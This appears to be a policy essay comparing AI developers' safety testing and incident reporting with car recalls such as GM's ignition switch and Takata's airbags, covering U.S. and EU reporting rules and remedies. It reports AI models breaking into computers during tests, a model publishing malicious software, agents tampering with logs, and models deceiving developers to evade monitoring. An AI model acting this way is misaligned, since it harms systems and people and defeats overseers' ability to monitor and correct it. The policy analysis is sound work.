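A carmaker that has doubts about a car's safety may keep selling it until the company or the government concludes that it has a safety defect. Until then, drivers bear the risk. Most current AI law in the United States works in much the same way. A developer sets its own danger thresholds, tests its own model and decides whether to release it.

AI developers have a better claim than GM did that their evidence is ambiguous. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) uses crash tests to explain why. Engineers know how speed and construction affect a collision, so a car that withstands a crash at 100 kilometers an hour should withstand a slower one. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI models, so a model that does well on a test may behave badly in a setting that seems only slightly different. Developers cannot calculate how a model will behave on its next task the way GM could calculate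 which key rings would turn a weak ignition switch on a rough road.

More testing may not show whether a model is safe, since rare failures take a huge number of runs to find and runs without failures cover only the situations tested. Developers could release nothing if they had to remove all doubt first, but letting them release a model whenever the evidence of danger is inconclusive leaves the public with nearly all the risk.

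Anthropic took a workable middle course with Claude Opus 4 in 2025 by adding safeguards when it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make weapons. GM could have applied the same standard after its salvage-yard tests by telling owners to take everything but the car key off their key rings while it worked out which cars to recall. Such a cheap precaution requires very little evidence. Neither industry has a good rule for the harder cases, where the only adequate precaution is expensive.

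### Takata's tests and developers' evaluations

Carmakers bought Takata's inflators based on Takata's reports of its own tests. Businesses, governments and the public rely similarly on AI developers' system cards. In both cases the tester profits from a good result and has a launch deadline, and most readers see a summary instead of the underlying data.

Nobody has shown that a leading AI developer falsified safety tests as Takata did. California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and monitoring, not of inventing test results. Several developers have published findings that embarrassed them. Anthropic said it distrusted some of its results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and did not use them to claim the model was safe.

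Outsiders can also check a developer more easily than carmakers could check Takata. Anyone with an account can test a public chatbot, while finding out how an inflator ages takes years or an expensive laboratory. But outsiders usually can't test the versions that developers run internally with the safeguards off, and those versions carried out the worst attacks of 2026. The public relies on what developers say about these versions nearly as much as Honda relied on what Takata said about its inflators.

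New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes it illegal for a developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its most advanced models, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. California has a similar ban, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. New York can fine large developers up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so even the smallest takes in $1 million in under 18 hours. Prosecutors put Takata's gain from its fraud at $481.8 million. A developer that stood to gain that much would have more to fear from fraud charges and lawsuits than from this act.

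### Where the comparison breaks down

The largest advantage AI developers have over carmakers is that they can withdraw a defective product faster. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it in hours, and every user gets the older version at once. A defective airbag stays in the car until the owner visits a dealer, which is one reason millions of Takata airbags are still on the road. Such a developer also lacks one of GM's excuses, a shortage of parts, because it can often restore the previous model.

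Withdrawing a model does not undo what it has already done. By the time Anthropic noticed the malicious software that Mythos 5 had published, outside systems had installed it. Withdrawal can also harm customers who have built services on the model. If a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, anyone can keep a copy and run it. A carmaker can look up the registered owners of a recalled car, but a developer has no list of the people who hold its weights and no way to make them stop using them. The decision to release such a model therefore matters far more than any later recall.

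Evidence of danger also tends to reach AI developers earlier than it reached carmakers. GM began to understand its defect from fatal crashes, whereas a developer can see a model break into a computer during a test and change course before anyone is hurt. The lawsuits over ChatGPT show that this does not always happen. Early evidence helps only if people take it seriously, and it is easy to put off acting on a test result with no victim, such as GM's torque readings of 2001.

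AI has no settled equivalent of the "safety defect" in American car law, a term whose meaning engineers and judges have argued over since the 1960s. New York defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths linked to its switch, but the switch would not have qualified because it killed people a few at a time in separate crashes. An AI model that harmed users one by one could also fall outside the definition.

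Finally, developers publish far more about their tests than carmakers did. Before GM's recall, buyers could not look up the torque of a Cobalt's switch. New York's act will require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model. Publishing test results makes a long deception harder to sustain, but it does little about dangers that the tests miss. Anthropic had described milder forms of the models' recklessness in its system cards and was still surprised by the break-ins.

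### What speed does to a delay

METR, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face, reported in November 2026 that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR's tasks mostly involve software. If the trend holds, time horizons grow during a delay of *t* months by a factor of

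2^(*t*/3.6).

GM's 20 months of silence after the salvage-yard tests would span about 5.6 doublings, a factor of about 47.

| Delay | Length | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| California's deadline for reporting an AI incident | 15 days | 1.1 times |
| Anthropic's false police tip, from event to disclosure | 81 days | 1.7 times |
| Anthropic's recognition of its January break-in, at least | 6 months | 3.2 times |
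| Average recall tied to a NHTSA investigation | 579 days | 39 times |
| GM, from salvage yard to recall | 20 months | 47 times |

These figures measure capability rather than danger. A model that can finish a task 47 times as long is not therefore 47 times as likely to hurt someone, and it may come with better safeguards. The factor of 47 also depends on the doubling time. If that were twice as long, the factor over 20 months would be about seven.

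A delay could do more harm in AI because developers quickly replace models with more capable ones. A 2005 Cobalt was still the same car in 2014, so the danger to each driver stayed roughly the same while GM investigated. An AI developer that took 20 months to deal with a fault would probably have replaced the model several times by then. Staff could close the case because the old model was gone, even though its successors might have the same fault. Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks contributed to its break-ins, and a developer that reuses such tasks could pass the problem on to a more capable model.

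The speed of AI development also means that a firm loses more by being cautious. Six weeks is a small part of a car's time on the market but more than a third of a doubling period in AI, and a competitor may use that time to get ahead. An AI firm is therefore likely to feel more pressure than GM did to explain away an awkward result, even though it can safely be wrong for less time.

### When must a developer report?

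The weak point of the five-day rule for carmakers is the event that starts the five days. Lawmakers writing rules for AI incidents have chosen different starting events.

| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| US car recalls | 5 working days | The maker determines that a defect is safety related; NHTSA says "knew or should have known" |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident |
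| New York, from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risks | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that it did |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | The developer becomes aware of the incident |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 if someone may have died; 2 for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The company becomes aware of the incident |

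The California terms come from the statute as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, and New York's come from the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). The Code of Practice is voluntary and covers developers of general-purpose models. Signatories must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organization, explains that the two-day limit applies when a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure or the developer reasonably suspects that it did. Article 73 covers AI systems that the EU classes as high-risk, and companies may send an incomplete first report and add to it later, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

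New York's rule best addresses GM's method of delay because the 72 hours start once staff know enough to form a reasonable belief, whether or not a committee has met. Under such a rule, GM would have had to report its switch problem within three days of the salvage-yard tests in May 2012. But the rule covers only facts the developer has learned, and most of the known AI delays occurred before anyone had read the relevant transcripts.

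The American laws also cover much less than the car rule. A carmaker must report an unreasonable risk even if no one has been hurt. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), California's law covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and it covers loss of control, or theft of or tampering with a model's weights, if death or injury results. The California State Senate page promoting the law mentions "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" without the condition of death or injury, so a reader could easily think the duty is broader than it is.

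Both states' laws also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. The behavior must occur outside a test designed to produce it and must show a materially greater catastrophic risk. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs during the attack on Hugging Face, which might qualify, but OpenAI could dispute nearly every part of that definition. An earlier version of New York's bill defined a safety incident by "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". That wording was closer to the law on car defects and would have been more useful for catching a danger early.

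AI incident reports are also less public than recall reports. NHTSA publishes recall notices, and carmakers must write to owners. California and New York keep developers' incident reports out of public records and will publish only anonymized annual summaries, starting in 2027 and 2028 respectively. Secrecy may encourage frank reports and keep attackers from learning of weaknesses, but a second company with the same faulty test environment may not hear about the first company's accident.

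EU regulators can go further. From August 2, 2026, the European Commission could demand information from makers of general-purpose models, inspect the models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission has also said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm network act legal doubts, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, whether that will hold in practice. A carmaker's lawyer would share that doubt, because a plaintiff can use the facts in a report even if the report admits nothing.

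### Four remedies and the case against them

GM's cases passed between people who could each assume that someone else was responsible. A developer could avoid this by naming one person who must decide, by a fixed date, what to do about each serious warning. Kroll and colleagues also favor senior safety roles and a culture that tolerates habitual critics. New York's earlier bill required developers to put senior staff in charge of compliance, but the final act only requires them to describe their internal governance.

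The best argument against relying on one person comes from GM, where Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer responsible for the switch, misled the colleagues who asked him about it. A single decision-maker can be wrong, hide a mistake, or give in to the chief executive who sets their pay. Giving one person the decision is still worthwhile if other people can see the open cases and the deadline, and if the decision-maker has to give written reasons for doing nothing.

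Preset triggers would commit a developer to a response before it knows which product or launch is at stake. GM could have required any airbag failure with the ignition out of the Run position to go to its recall committee within 30 days. AI developers already publish danger thresholds, and California and New York require large developers to do so. But developers set these thresholds themselves, and under New York's act a firm may change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

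The main objection to triggers is that they cause false alarms. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs. Suppose a monitor caught five of the six but also flagged 1 percent of harmless runs. It would raise about 1,410 false alarms, so only one alarm in 283 would be real. A developer that halted work at every alarm would never finish a model, and its staff would soon ignore the monitor. Some of Anthropic's reviewers did dismiss correct warnings about training tasks as false alarms.

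A better trigger would match the response to the strength of the evidence. After one alarm, the firm could require someone to read the transcript within a day. After a confirmed break-in, it could stop that kind of test until it has found the cause. Even well-designed triggers cover only dangers that someone anticipated, so a developer also needs a way to act on vague doubts like those of the testers who found GPT-4o slightly off.

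Outsiders with access to Takata's raw data could have exposed the company years earlier, since its reports misstated its results. AI developers could let independent investigators read transcripts and rerun tests. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues at Stanford University propose a related system for AI, which would collect reports of harmful events from developers and users, as similar systems do in healthcare and transportation. Governments want more information than developers are giving them. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. The Pennsylvania Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that 15 states were pressing the company for answers about the breach.

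Raw transcripts can contain users' private conversations, trade secrets and working methods of attack, so publishing them could cause the harm that the tests are meant to prevent. People who have the records can also misunderstand them. NHTSA had the Cobalt's crash recorder data in 2007 and misread it, and some of the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack were spoofed. METR's six days inside OpenAI suggest a reasonable compromise: qualified investigators could read the records on the company's premises and publish their conclusions. The investigators would need to choose which period to examine, whereas OpenAI chose it for METR.

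Protected reporting helps when employees know something their firm is hiding. One Hyundai engineer revealed a great deal by taking documents to NHTSA. California protects employees at AI companies who disclose evidence of a critical risk. New York's final act left out the whistleblower protections and outside audits in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

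Employers can fairly object that a leaked transcript may help attackers, that some employees will be mistaken or have a grudge, and that colleagues may stop writing frankly if any message could reach a regulator. GM's engineers already avoided taking notes for fear of lawyers, and fear of informants could have the same effect. A confidential channel to a government office with technical staff would address the first objection better than leaving employees to choose between silence and the press. It would also have made it clearer to the three researchers OpenAI dismissed whom they could talk to. Whistleblower protection would have done little at GM before 2012, because no employee had yet put the whole explanation together, and it cannot reveal a break-in recorded in a transcript that nobody has read.
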